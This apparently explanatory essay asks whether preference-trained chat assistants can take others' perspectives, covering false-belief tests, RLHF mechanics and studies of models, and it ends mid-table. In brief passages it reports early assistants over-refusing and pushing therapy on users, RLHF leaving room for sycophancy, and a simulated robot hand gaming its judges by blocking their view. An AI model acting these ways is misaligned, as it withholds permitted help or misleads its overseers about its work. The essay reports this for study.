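# Whether preference-trained language assistants can take the perspective of others

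## What it means to take another's perspective

Perspective-taking is working out how a situation looks to a particular other person, given what that person sees, knows, wants or feels. Psychologists have studied it in children and adults for decades. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that predict how a text continues. In a further stage called preference training, developers train them on judgements of which of two answers is better, with the aim of making them helpful and harmless. People disagree about whether assistants trained this way can take another's perspective, and about whether preference training affects whether they can.

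Suppose someone types, "My father has just found out he has atrial fibrillation. What should I know?" The condition is an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, and doctors can usually control it. How much of this to include, and in what order, depends on who is asking. A cardiac nurse already knows it and may want to compare blood thinners for a man of eighty with weak kidneys. Someone new to the term needs a plain definition first. Aims also differ, since one person may be preparing questions for the cardiologist while another has to decide tonight whether the father can still fly on Saturday. A frightened reader will also react differently from a curious one to a reply that opens with stroke statistics, even if the statistics are correct. The message contains almost none of this information, so an assistant can only infer it from the word "just", the open-ended question,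 and anything said earlier in the conversation.

### Theory of mind and perspective-taking

David Premack and Guy Woodruff coined the term "theory of mind" in 1978. According to the psychologist Alan Leslie (1994), they meant the ability to predict, explain and interpret what agents do in terms of their mental states. The vocabulary has since become inconsistent. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) asked 45 researchers to agree on common definitions. Two thirds of the panel treated "theory of mind" and "mentalizing" as strict synonyms. The panel recommended using "mentalizing" for the general ability and keeping "theory of mind" for one way of exercising it, which is to apply everyday rules of thumb about minds, such as that different people think different things.

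Work on language models has mostly kept the older, broader usage. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, still define theory of mind as "the ability to track the mental states of others". This broad sense suits research on machines because it applies however a machine arrives at its answer. In this sense, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge, wants and feelings to others and to predict behaviour from these. Perspective-taking is narrower, and means applying that ability to one person's situation. For example, someone may know that people with a sick parent tend to worry, but not have considered how a particular daughter sees her own situation.

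What there is to work out about a person falls roughly into three kinds.

- **What the person sees.** Psychologists distinguish judging whether something is in another's sight at all (level 1) from judging how the scene looks from where the other stands (level 2). Two people at a table may both see a numeral on a sheet of paper, which is a 6 to one and a 9 to the other. In a text conversation the nearest equivalent is what each party has read. An assistant that has just processed a contract may refer to "the third clause" in a reply to someone who has never opened the file.
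- **What the person knows or believes.** This includes ignorance and error. The daughter may never have heard of atrial fibrillation, or she may think it is a kind of heart attack.
- **What the person feels or wants.** She may be afraid, and she may want reassurance more than information, or the reverse.

An assistant that makes one kind of judgement correctly may still get the others wrong. For example, it could choose vocabulary that suits a beginner but fail to notice that the beginner is frightened.

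### The false-belief task

The standard test of whether someone can attribute a belief is a short story. *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) adapted a puppet play by Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner into the version that became famous. In it, Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes out. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally then comes back, and the person being tested has to say where she will look for the marble.

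Sally will look in the basket. The child taking the test knows the marble is in the box, but Sally has not learned this, so it cannot affect what she does. Leslie (2000) points out that the prediction needs two mental states, her desire for the marble and her belief about where it is. If she no longer wanted the marble, she would not go looking for it, whatever she believed about its location.

The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could give the right answer by naming the marble's location, without considering what Sally believes. Testers usually also ask where the marble really is, to check that the child has followed the story. Children generally pass from about the age of four.

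The task extends to beliefs about beliefs. Suppose that Sally glances back through the window as she leaves and sees Anne move the marble to the box, but Anne does not notice her. Sally now knows where the marble is and will look in the box. But Anne thinks that Sally believes it is in the basket, so she expects Sally to look there. Anne has a second-order belief, which is a belief about what someone else believes. Each further layer raises the order by one. According to *Growing decision-making* (2026), people can manage third-order reasoning ("I think that you think that he thinks...") by late adolescence.

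### Reporting, predicting, acting and caring

Writers on theory of mind often conflate four achievements that can occur separately. Suppose the daughter in our example believes that atrial fibrillation is a heart attack. An assistant *reports* her belief if it states it when asked what she believes. It *predicts* from the belief if it can also tell that she is likely to ring her father and send him to an emergency department. It *acts* on the belief if, without being asked about her beliefs, it opens its reply to her by explaining that atrial fibrillation is not a heart attack. Researchers call this third ability functional theory of mind, which means using an inference about another mind to choose one's own action. An assistant *cares* about her if it gives weight to how things turn out for her.

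The gap between being able to take another's perspective and actually doing so is well documented in human adults. In an experiment that Boaz Keysar and colleagues published in 2000, one player, the director, told another which objects to move around an array of boxes. The second player could see every object, but the director could not. If the director asked for the small candle, for example, and only the second player could see the smallest one, the director had to mean a different candle. Yet most players looked first at objects that only they could see, and occasionally reached for them, before turning to an object that both could see. Keysar, Lin and Barr (2003), in *Limits on theory of mind use in adults*, concluded from later experiments of this type that even adults do not reliably use their theory of mind to interpret what others do.

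*Conversational expectations account for apparent limits on theory of mind use* disputes that reading. It reports replications with scripted and unscripted directors, and argues that the scripted instructions were uncooperative because they gave the listener too little information. A listener who expects a speaker to be as clear as the situation requires may reasonably misinterpret such instructions. This objection concerns why the players erred. It doesn't challenge the point that matters for assistants, which is that a person can be able to say what a partner sees and still act as if the partner saw everything. Early work on language models found a similar gap. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, cite a 2023 study in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2, both long since superseded, tracked characters' beliefs but struggled to turn them into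 actions.

People can understand others without caring about them, and deception is the clearest case. Keller and Eisenmann explain that to plant a false belief, a deceiver has to grasp that others can hold false beliefs and plan around the one the victim is meant to have, so a swindler may be very good at taking perspectives. *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking* (Stietz, Jauk and colleagues, 2019) reviews behavioural and neural evidence that sharing a feeling and identifying it are also separate capacities. An assistant's warm tone is therefore poor evidence that it has judged the user's state correctly, and judging that state correctly is no evidence of goodwill.

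### How people get other minds wrong

Machines are usually measured against humans, who are far from perfect at taking another's perspective. Their best-known error is to project their own view onto others. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, propose that people start from their own view and adjust it in small steps until they reach an estimate that seems plausible. Because they stop at the plausible estimate closest to their own view, they usually adjust too little.

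Their first study used messages on an answering machine. In one story, Tom sees a comedian and then leaves his friend Steve a message saying how hilarious the man was. Half of the students read that Tom had loved the show, and half that he had hated it. Steve does not know which is true and hears the same words either way, so students should have predicted the same interpretation whichever version they read. Instead, on a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic), their predictions averaged 0.34 after stories with a bad outcome and −0.27 after stories with a good one. Students judging what Tom meant averaged 0.61 and −0.52. The predictors had moved roughly halfway from their own reading to the middle of the scale.

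Adjustment also takes time and effort. When Epley and colleagues gave students three seconds to answer, the students expected listeners to hear sarcasm in 66% of the messages after a bad outcome and 28% after a good one. Students told to take their time answered 50% and 45%, a gap too small to count as a reliable bias. In another study, people who knew which of two cups held Coke and which held Pepsi guessed, on average, that 64.8% of uninformed tasters could tell them apart. The true figure in a pretest was 50%, or chance. When people were offered a $50 prize for the best estimate, their average guess fell to 54.4%.

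People seem to judge others' feelings in the same way. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that people first estimate how they themselves would react, then correct for differences between themselves and the other person.

Trying to imagine another person's position can reduce egocentric error, but it does not seem to make people more accurate in general. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested this in 25 experiments, with tasks that ranged from reading emotions in strangers' faces to predicting a spouse's opinions. Some participants also took an adult version of the false-belief task, in which a girl's violin ends up in a different container while she is outside. Four experiments used this task. Without special instructions, participants' estimates of the chance that she would look first in the container where they, but not she, knew the violin was averaged 21% to 39%.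 When participants were told to put themselves in her shoes, the averages fell to between 17% and 30%. Across all 25 experiments, however, the effect of perspective taking on accuracy was small and negative (d = −0.23, a bit under a quarter of a standard deviation).

The two results are consistent because a person's own view is often a decent guide to someone else's. Married couples, for example, tend to agree. A husband who ignores his own opinion when guessing his wife's has to rely on something else, which may be less accurate.

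The last of the experiments tested another method, asking the other person directly, with 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some predictors used whatever strategy they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and the rest spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements.

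| What the predictor did | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had right | Confidence (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy | 4.90 | 12.60 | 7.30 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 | 7.05 |
| Asked about the even-numbered half | 7.43 | 14.45 | 7.00 |
| Asked about the odd-numbered half | 6.35 | 13.53 | 6.65 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 | 7.55 |

Blind guessing would give about three. The drop from 4.90 to 3.95 could be due to chance, but those who imagined did significantly worse than those with a free choice of strategy on a finer measure, the average distance between prediction and answer. Asking helped a great deal. To some extent the design guaranteed this, since the predictors asked about the same statements they then had to predict, and those who asked about only half of them did no better on the other half. More surprisingly, confidence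 ratings hardly differed between the groups, so people who had just heard the answers felt about as sure as people who had imagined them.

Eyal and colleagues caution that people may lie when asked, or may not know their own minds. The comparison groups were also already predicting what someone else thought, so the experiments do not rule out that a reminder to consider another person helps someone who would otherwise not have done so. But the experiments are evidence against the hope that more imagining can make up for missing information. An assistant that lacks the facts about the daughter's situation is in the same position as the husbands and wives, and asking a short clarifying question may help it more than inferring at length.

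### Two questions about assistants

Asking whether preference-trained assistants can take the perspective of the people they deal with could mean asking whether they match people's answers or whether they match the computation by which people reach them. Hu and colleagues draw this distinction and compare it to multiplication, where a program with a table of stored products may give the same results as a person without having learned to multiply. For a user with a question about her father, the right answer may be all that matters, but the computation matters once she describes a situation that no stored pattern covers.

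The other question is whether preference training affects a model's ability to take another's perspective. A model might learn this from predicting text alone, since stories, letters and arguments are full of people who are mistaken about things or want different things. Preference training might then strengthen the ability, weaken it, leave it unchanged, or change only how readily the model uses it. Even a high score on a false-belief task can't show which of these happened if only the finished assistant is tested, so the same model has to be compared before and after preference training.

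## How preference training makes an assistant helpful and harmless

A chat assistant starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Everything its developers do to it afterwards is called post-training. They usually begin with instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers to requests, and then move on to preference training, in which it learns from a judge's choices between two answers. Whether preference training affects perspective-taking depends partly on how much the model can learn from those choices about the people it talks to.

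### From predicting text to answering

A base model given the question about atrial fibrillation may answer it, but it may also produce three more questions or a stranger's complaint about beta blockers, since any of these could follow the question on a health forum. The model has learned what people tend to write next, which often isn't what would help the person asking.

In instruction tuning, developers collect requests, write or select a good answer to each, and train the model to predict those answers. Afterwards, the model usually responds to a question by answering it. But the method needs someone to provide the right answer, and an open-ended question has many acceptable ones. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater can often say which of two replies is safer or more helpful without being able to write the ideal reply.

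Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses such comparisons. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to revealed preference theory in economics, which holds that one can learn about people's goals from their behaviour. Developers first collect judgements of the model's outputs, then fit a second model to imitate those judgements, and finally train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly.

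### From choices to scores

The second model is a preference model, or reward model. Its input is a conversation with a reply at the end, and its output is a single number. Developers interpret these numbers with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then the predicted probability that a judge will prefer A is

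P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Suppose the preference model gives a score of 2 to a reply that explains atrial fibrillation in plain words and a score of 1 to a reply full of drug names. The predicted probability that a judge will choose the plain reply is then 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give about 95%.

Developers train the preference model to minimise its average penalty across comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's choice. If the model scores the plain reply 2 and the technical reply 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the judge chose the plain reply and 1.31 if the judge chose the technical one.

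Only the gap between the scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so a high score means that a reply is better than other replies to the same message, not that it is good. The 73% could describe judges who are all unsure, or a group in which about three in four firmly prefer the plain reply and the rest the technical one.

### From scores to behaviour

In the last step, the language model writes replies to a large stock of messages and the preference model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The scores are most reliable for replies similar to those that people have judged, and a model under strong pressure to raise them may end up with strange replies that score well and that no judge would like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

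total reward = preference score − λ × KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here, each reply that the trained model writes has a ratio, which is the probability that the trained model gives that reply divided by the probability that the starting model gives it. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over those replies. A divergence of 10 means that the ratio is typically about 22,000. A ratio this large can come from small changes in the probability of each word, because those changes multiply and a reply may run to hundreds of words. The number λ sets how strongly training penalizes divergence from the starting model.

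In theory, this objective has an exact solution, which Zhao derives. The best trained model's probability for each reply is the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(score/λ), then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives only two replies, a plain one 20% of the time and a technical one 80% of the time. If their scores are 2 and 1 and λ is 1, training should raise the plain reply to about 40%. If λ is 0.5, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is smaller, and the plain reply rises to about 65%.

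In this idealised picture, preference training only changes how likely the model is to give each reply it could already have written, so it could bring out an existing ability to take perspectives but not create one. In practice, nobody can list every possible reply, so developers approximate the ideal solution by adjusting a network. That network also handles messages nobody has judged, and what it learns from one kind of message may carry over to others.

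Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the language model without a separate preference model or reinforcement learning. It uses the same solution in reverse, to infer scores from a change in the probabilities. When the plain reply goes from 20% to 40% and the technical one from 80% to 60%, with λ at 1, the implied gap between their scores is about 1. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the language model until the gaps predict the judges' choices. Each update makes the chosen reply more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the updates are larger where the model still ranks the pair wrongly. DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, but Zhao notes that it learns only from the pairs already in the data unless developers collect new ones.

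### The 2022 study

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used RLHF to train for helpfulness and harmlessness together. Their largest models, now long obsolete, had 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. OpenAI's slightly earlier InstructGPT also learned from comparisons, but was not trained for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues started from a model trained to behave as if it always had a set of exemplary conversations in its prompt, and did not use instruction tuning.

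The judges were crowdworkers, mostly based in the United States and recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. When the researchers looked for people to keep working with, roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data. The researchers chose among these workers mainly by how varied and sophisticated their conversations were, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. The researchers later judged a sample of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

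At each turn of a conversation, a worker wrote a message, saw two replies, and picked the one with which to go on. The instructions came in two versions:

- For **helpfulness**, workers asked for help with any task that could be done in text, such as editing a document or talking over a decision, and chose the more helpful and honest reply.
- For **harmlessness**, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery or using toxic language, and chose the more *harmful* reply. This kind of deliberate attack is known as red-teaming.

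Bai and colleagues deliberately left "helpful" and "harmless" undefined and let the workers follow their intuitions. In this study, "helpful" therefore meant whatever the workers preferred when they wanted help, and "harmless" meant the opposite of what they chose when they were trying to provoke harmful replies. The researchers told the workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

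The data came in three batches, each from a better set of models than the last.

| Where the replies came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The starting model, with an early preference model picking the best of several replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated roughly weekly for about five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

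Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other, systematically favouring the wrong reply. Larger preference models trained on both kinds learned to handle both goals. The conflict also affected the assistants. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, and recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure.

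Bai and colleagues attribute the problem to how they collected the data. A model can score well against red-teamers by simply refusing, which is easier to learn than being useful. The red-teamers also always continued from the worse reply, so the data contained few examples of good answers late in a difficult conversation. The researchers had hoped the model would act more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and trying to talk the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness messages.

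The weekly updates addressed a different weakness, which is that preference models become less reliable at high scores because they are trained on few replies that good. The researchers had workers compare replies from the newest assistants, added these comparisons to the old ones, and retrained both the preference model and the assistant. Good replies proved harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. The final preference model matched the workers' choices on 74% of test pairs from the first batch, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. To check that the newer data helped because of its quality and not just its quantity, the team trained two assistants on equal numbers of comparisons, one from the first batch alone and the other from all three. Workers clearly preferred the assistant trained on all three.

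Many people had worried that such training would make models less capable. Bai and colleagues tested this on seven standard sets of questions covering school science, exam subjects, trivia, and the completion of passages and everyday scenes. Without worked examples in the prompt, their two largest models did better after RLHF on all but the trivia questions, and with examples they did about as well as before. The smaller models got worse. This is good evidence against a general loss of ability in large models, but none of the tests measures whether a model can tell what a mistaken person believes or how a reply would strike a particular reader, so a loss or gain in perspective-taking could have gone unnoticed.

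The study also briefly considers whether training adds abilities or only selects among existing ones. For much of the training, the preference score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, as one would expect if the model were moving only a short way from its starting point. Bai and colleagues conjecture that, where this pattern holds, RLHF may be concentrating the model on things it could already do, but they call the question "subtle, perhaps ill-defined".

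### What a comparison records and what it leaves out

A comparison consists of a conversation, two possible replies, and a record of which one the judge chose. Bai and colleagues also asked how strong each preference was, but used the answers only to discard near-ties. The comparisons leave out much that matters for perspective-taking.

- *The reason for the choice.* Zhao gives the example of two answers to a medical question. The judge prefers the one that is more cautious and admits uncertainty over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. The choice doesn't show how much the judge valued caution, how much they minded length, or how they would rank two longer answers.
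- *The eventual user.* Bai and colleagues' workers judged replies to messages they had written themselves, so they at least knew what they had meant. But they were doing paid work, and a woman whose father has just had a diagnosis brings different fears to the same words. Other developers may use expert raters or AI judges, who have to guess what the writer wanted.
- *What happens next.* The judge chooses on reading the replies. Whether the daughter understood the answer, slept that night or put the right question to the cardiologist comes later. Casper and colleagues stress that RLHF therefore trains on approval, which may differ from real benefit and leaves room for sycophancy. They add that long conversations are expensive to judge and so tend to be scarce in the data.
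- *Other people.* The father has a stake in the answer too, but nobody asks him.
- *Replies that were not on offer.* If neither reply asks what the daughter already knows, the judge cannot reward asking.

A robotics experiment that Casper and colleagues cite shows how training can go wrong when the judges can't see everything that matters. People judged a simulated robot hand from flat images of a three-dimensional scene. Because they approved what looked like grasping, the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of moving to the object.

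Preference comparisons can carry some information about other people's minds. If judges regularly prefer plain explanations for people who seem new to a subject and technical ones for people who use its vocabulary, a preference model has to pick up signs of how much the reader knows to predict those choices. How much it learns depends on who the judges are, which pairs they see and how carefully they read, none of which the Bradley–Terry formula specifies.

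### AI judges, written principles and character

Developers no longer rely only on people for these judgements. Zhao lists AI feedback as a source of preference labels, alongside human annotators and experts. Another model compares the two replies, usually with written instructions on what to look for. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the judge. No such check exists for whether a reply suited a frightened daughter, so that part of training still depends on the judgement of a person or a model.

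Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI. During training, the model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, which reduces the reliance on human feedback (Fortune, 2026). The company's 2023 post *Claude’s Constitution* gives two reasons for the method: outsiders can read the principles, and fewer people have to look at disturbing material to train a model to avoid it. At that time, the principles were a list drawn from sources as different as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service.

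A much longer document replaced the list in January 2026. It gives reasons and describes a character, whereas the list mostly contained rules. Its lead author, the philosopher Amanda Askell, told Valentine (2026) in the interview *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that it is meant to let Claude "use good judgment in difficult cases". Anthropic's work, as described on its *Alignment* page, now includes developing a suitable persona for the assistant, often called character training.

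Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote most of *Claude's Constitution* (2026), explain why they prefer judgement to rules. Anthropic currently believes that training even a narrow behaviour can change a model's broader understanding of itself. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. A model that learned to follow this rule even when it did not serve the person might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about helping them. The early assistants of 2022 behaved similarly when users expressed displeasure, which Bai and colleagues treated as an imbalance in the data. By the constitution's reasoning, such behaviour could also teach a model bad character, so a fault in a few kinds of conversation could weaken its attention to people in all of them.

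### What developers now ask for

The meaning of helpfulness has changed accordingly. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to attend to several layers of what a person wants, which they distinguish from naive instruction-following and "pleasing the user". Claude should interpret the person's immediate desire "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new arguments. Claude should also consider the person's final goals. A programmer who asks for one bug to be fixed wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices. It should also follow standards that people wouldn't think to state, such as staying in the same programming language, respect people's right to make their own decisions, and pay attention to their long-term wellbeing.

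For the daughter, this would mean noticing that she asked what she should *know*, that she probably wants to keep her father safe, that she may not want to look up unfamiliar words, and that she may be scared. The constitution recommends that Claude think about which response would be "ideal from the person's perspective". It also says Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, but should avoid needless clarifying questions in simple tasks. To do both, a model has to judge how much it doesn't know about the person.

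OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. A version from October 2025 already listed misunderstanding the task as a risk, giving the example of an assistant that deletes things when asked to "clean up my desktop". In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the current version on 29 October 2026, OpenAI writes that models "need to understand human intentions and values" to act well when their instructions don't cover a situation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection headed "consider context carefully" explains how models should use earlier conversations and stored memories to judge what people intend.

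In *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, Loupia (2026) describes an example from the new version that involves people outside the conversation. A user who has told ChatGPT in another chat that she is pregnant asks it to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant. The message must not mention the pregnancy. To write it correctly, a model has to distinguish the information it has from what the colleagues know and what the user would want them to know.

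Both companies therefore now ask for perspective-taking explicitly. This is much stronger evidence of what they want than of what their models do. Askell and Carlsmith say that Claude may not always live up to the document. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new Model Spec with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples show little about how to handle hard cases, because several considerations already settle the answers. This criticism may apply to the pregnancy example, since ordinary discretion about health would give the same answer without considering what the colleagues know.

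Written principles also leave the judge with much of the original difficulty. To pick the reply that better suits the daughter, an AI judge must work out what she knows and fears from the same two sentences the assistant had. If it misreads her, training will reward the assistant for making the same mistake.

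## The case that these assistants do take others' perspectives

Two arguments, which could both be true, support the view that assistants can take another person's perspective. One is that a model learns to do this from text, before it is trained as an assistant. The other is that assistant training adds to the ability, because judges prefer replies that suit the person who asked.

### A by-product of learning language

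A program that predicts the next word of a story will do better if it keeps track of what each character knows. For example, if a letter to a character gets lost, what she says later depends on her not having read it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (preprint 2023, published in *PNAS* in 2024), Kosinski argues that theory of mind may have emerged in language models this way, without anyone designing it. In children, too, language ability and theory of mind are correlated, and those with little exposure to language develop theory of mind late.

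Kosinski tested the idea with 40 new false-belief tasks, written by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. Half resemble the Sally–Anne story, and the other half involve a misleading label. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and reads the label without looking inside. The model then completes two sentences, one about what Sam sees when she opens the bag and one about what she tells a friend she has found. The right answers are popcorn and chocolate.

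A model could pass a false-belief story by assuming that characters are always wrong. Each task therefore has three control stories in which Sam is not mistaken, because she looks inside first, the label is correct, or a cousin tells her what the bag contains. Swapping popcorn and chocolate in all four stories makes eight scenarios. To solve one task, a model had to complete all 16 sentences correctly. Someone choosing at random between the two words would do this about once in 65,000 attempts.

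The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, including 90% of those with labels and 60% of those with moved objects. Kosinski compares this to the performance of six-year-olds in earlier studies, which mostly used more lenient scoring. Two slightly older OpenAI models solved 20%, and the smallest models solved none. Adding the controls lowered the score of one of the older models, GPT-3-davinci-003, from 60% to 20%, so most of its apparent success did not depend on tracking beliefs reliably. The controls lowered GPT-4's score much less.

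GPT-4's predictions also changed at sensible points. When Kosinski revealed the popcorn story one sentence at a time, GPT-4 at first predicted that Sam would tell her friend about popcorn. Its prediction shifted towards chocolate when the story mentioned the label, and settled on chocolate once the story made clear that Sam had not looked inside.

Hu and colleagues list other results from the same period that support the same conclusion, including one in which GPT-4 did at least as well as people on tests of indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. All these models are now obsolete, and researchers dispute how to interpret their scores. Tomer Ullman found small changes to two of Kosinski's tasks that made GPT-3-davinci-003 fail them. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, want further controls of the kind used in animal research,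 to rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, mainly studied an open model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. They found a group of components that track whether a representation still matches the current state of the world. These components behave similarly whether the outdated representation is Sally's belief or an old photograph, which involves no mind. This fits the more modest idea that text prediction produces general skills that also work for beliefs, though the researchers leave open whether the model also has machinery specific to belief.

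The three models that did best in Kosinski's study had also been through RLHF, so his results cannot show that training on text alone is enough. They fit the second argument equally well.

### Why reward might favour reading the asker

The second argument runs in four steps.

1. People who ask for help prefer replies that suit them. Someone new to atrial fibrillation picks the plain explanation, and a cardiac nurse picks the comparison of blood thinners.
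2. A preference model can predict both choices only if its scores depend on who is asking.
3. Training moves the assistant towards replies with high scores. An assistant that gives everyone the same reply loses reward whenever that reply doesn't suit the person.
4. Training therefore strengthens whatever in the network helps to tell the nurse from the newcomer.

A made-up example shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose half the people asking are nurses and half are newcomers, and a reply scores 2 if it suits the person and 0 if it doesn't. An assistant that always gives the plain reply, which suits only the newcomers, averages 1. One that correctly guesses which kind of person is asking 80% of the time averages 1.6, and one that always guesses correctly averages 2.

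The incentive to tailor replies is weaker if a compromise is available. Suppose a reply that starts simply and ends with the drug comparison scores 1.5 with everyone. Tailoring then scores higher on average only if the assistant guesses correctly more than 75% of the time, and an assistant that starts out less accurate may learn to give the compromise instead. The argument is therefore most convincing where people leave clear signs of what they need, or where no single reply suits everyone.

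van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing training with childhood. Children are rewarded for cooperating in conversation and risk exclusion if they don't, so they learn to coordinate with the other person's point of view. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest that what they call instruction tuning does something similar for models. They use the term broadly, to include people ranking replies and reinforcement learning from those rankings, so their argument covers preference training too. They also think that a base model has already learned most of what it needs, and that tuning teaches it to apply this knowledge appropriately.

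### Early comparisons of tuned and untuned models

In spring 2023, van Duijn and colleagues compared four base models and seven tuned models with 73 children aged 7 to 10. The tests went beyond simple false beliefs to stories that required second-order reasoning and stories in which people did not mean what they said. In one, a girl who wanted a rabbit for Christmas got a pile of books and told her parents she was happy with them. A third test used longer stories with several layers of belief. The researchers also rewrote the better-known stories, in case the models had memorised them.

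Averaged over all the tests, no base model reached the children's level. Several of the large tuned models did, with GPT-4 well ahead of the rest. Three of the four base models did beat the children on the first-order Sally–Anne stories, but the children averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on these, probably because they had to read on a screen, type their answers and explain them. Two tuned models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, fell well below the children when a second-order story was completely new. Rewriting the stories about lies, jokes and sarcasm made almost no difference to the larger tuned models.

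In *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022) concluded that GPT-3 lacked this kind of social intelligence. In March 2023 they added an appendix on newer OpenAI models, with mixed results. One of their tests, SocialIQA, asks about motives and reactions in everyday situations. In one question, Aubrey babysits Tracy's children all summer, and the model must pick what Tracy will want to do next. The correct answer is to let Aubrey know she is appreciated, but GPT-3 chose saving up for a vacation, which fits Aubrey better than Tracy. When Sap and colleagues compared the probabilities models gave to each answer, GPT-3 scored 45%, a version with instruction tuning 53%, and a version with RLHF 55%. GPT-4, which was instead asked to choose a lettered option, scored 79%, within ten points of people.

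On the other test, ToMi, which uses Sally–Anne stories, the newer models improved only on questions of fact. On questions about what characters believed, the best of them scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training taught the models to track beliefs in general. The SocialIQA gains are also uncertain, because OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data contained some material from a collection of tests that includes SocialIQA.

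Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, found that models responded differently to being given two worked examples and an instruction to think step by step. They tested four OpenAI models on 16 other short stories, 20 times each, with and without this help. In one story, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress, and her sister borrows them while Sarah is out and puts them under the bed. The model is asked whether Sarah assumes that the shoes are still under her dress. The unaided scores below for the first three models are approximate, calculated from the differences the researchers report.

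| Model | Training after text prediction | Unaided | With examples and step-by-step instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci-2 | Instruction tuning | 68% | No improvement |
| Davinci-3 | Instruction tuning and RLHF | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Instruction tuning and RLHF, then adapted for conversation | 50% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | Includes RLHF, few details published | 79% | 100% |

People scored 87%. Davinci-2, the only model without RLHF, was also the only one that the prompts did not help, although it was about the same size as the next two. Moghaddam and Honey suggest that RLHF may have enabled the other models to use the prompts. If so, preference training could help a model use an ability better without raising its unaided score.

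Without help from prompts, however, Davinci-2, the only model without RLHF, scored higher than two of the models with it. The researchers attributed GPT-3.5-Turbo's low score mainly to caution, because it often answered that the story did not contain enough information, which usually counted as wrong. On the stories that were hardest for Davinci-3 and GPT-4, prompts with worked examples about photographs also helped, so the benefit was not specific to examples about minds. Because only one model lacked RLHF, any other difference in how OpenAI trained it could explain the result.

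### Beliefs about beliefs about beliefs

*LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to adults and to more deeply nested beliefs. The researchers tested the models between February 2023 and January 2024. They wrote seven stories about situations such as infidelity and competition at work, each with 20 statements to judge true or false. Half the statements are about facts, and the rest are about mental states nested two to six layers deep. The count includes the reader's own thought, so "I think you believe" has two layers. More than 29,000 people in the UK each judged one statement.

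| | Correct about minds | Correct about facts |
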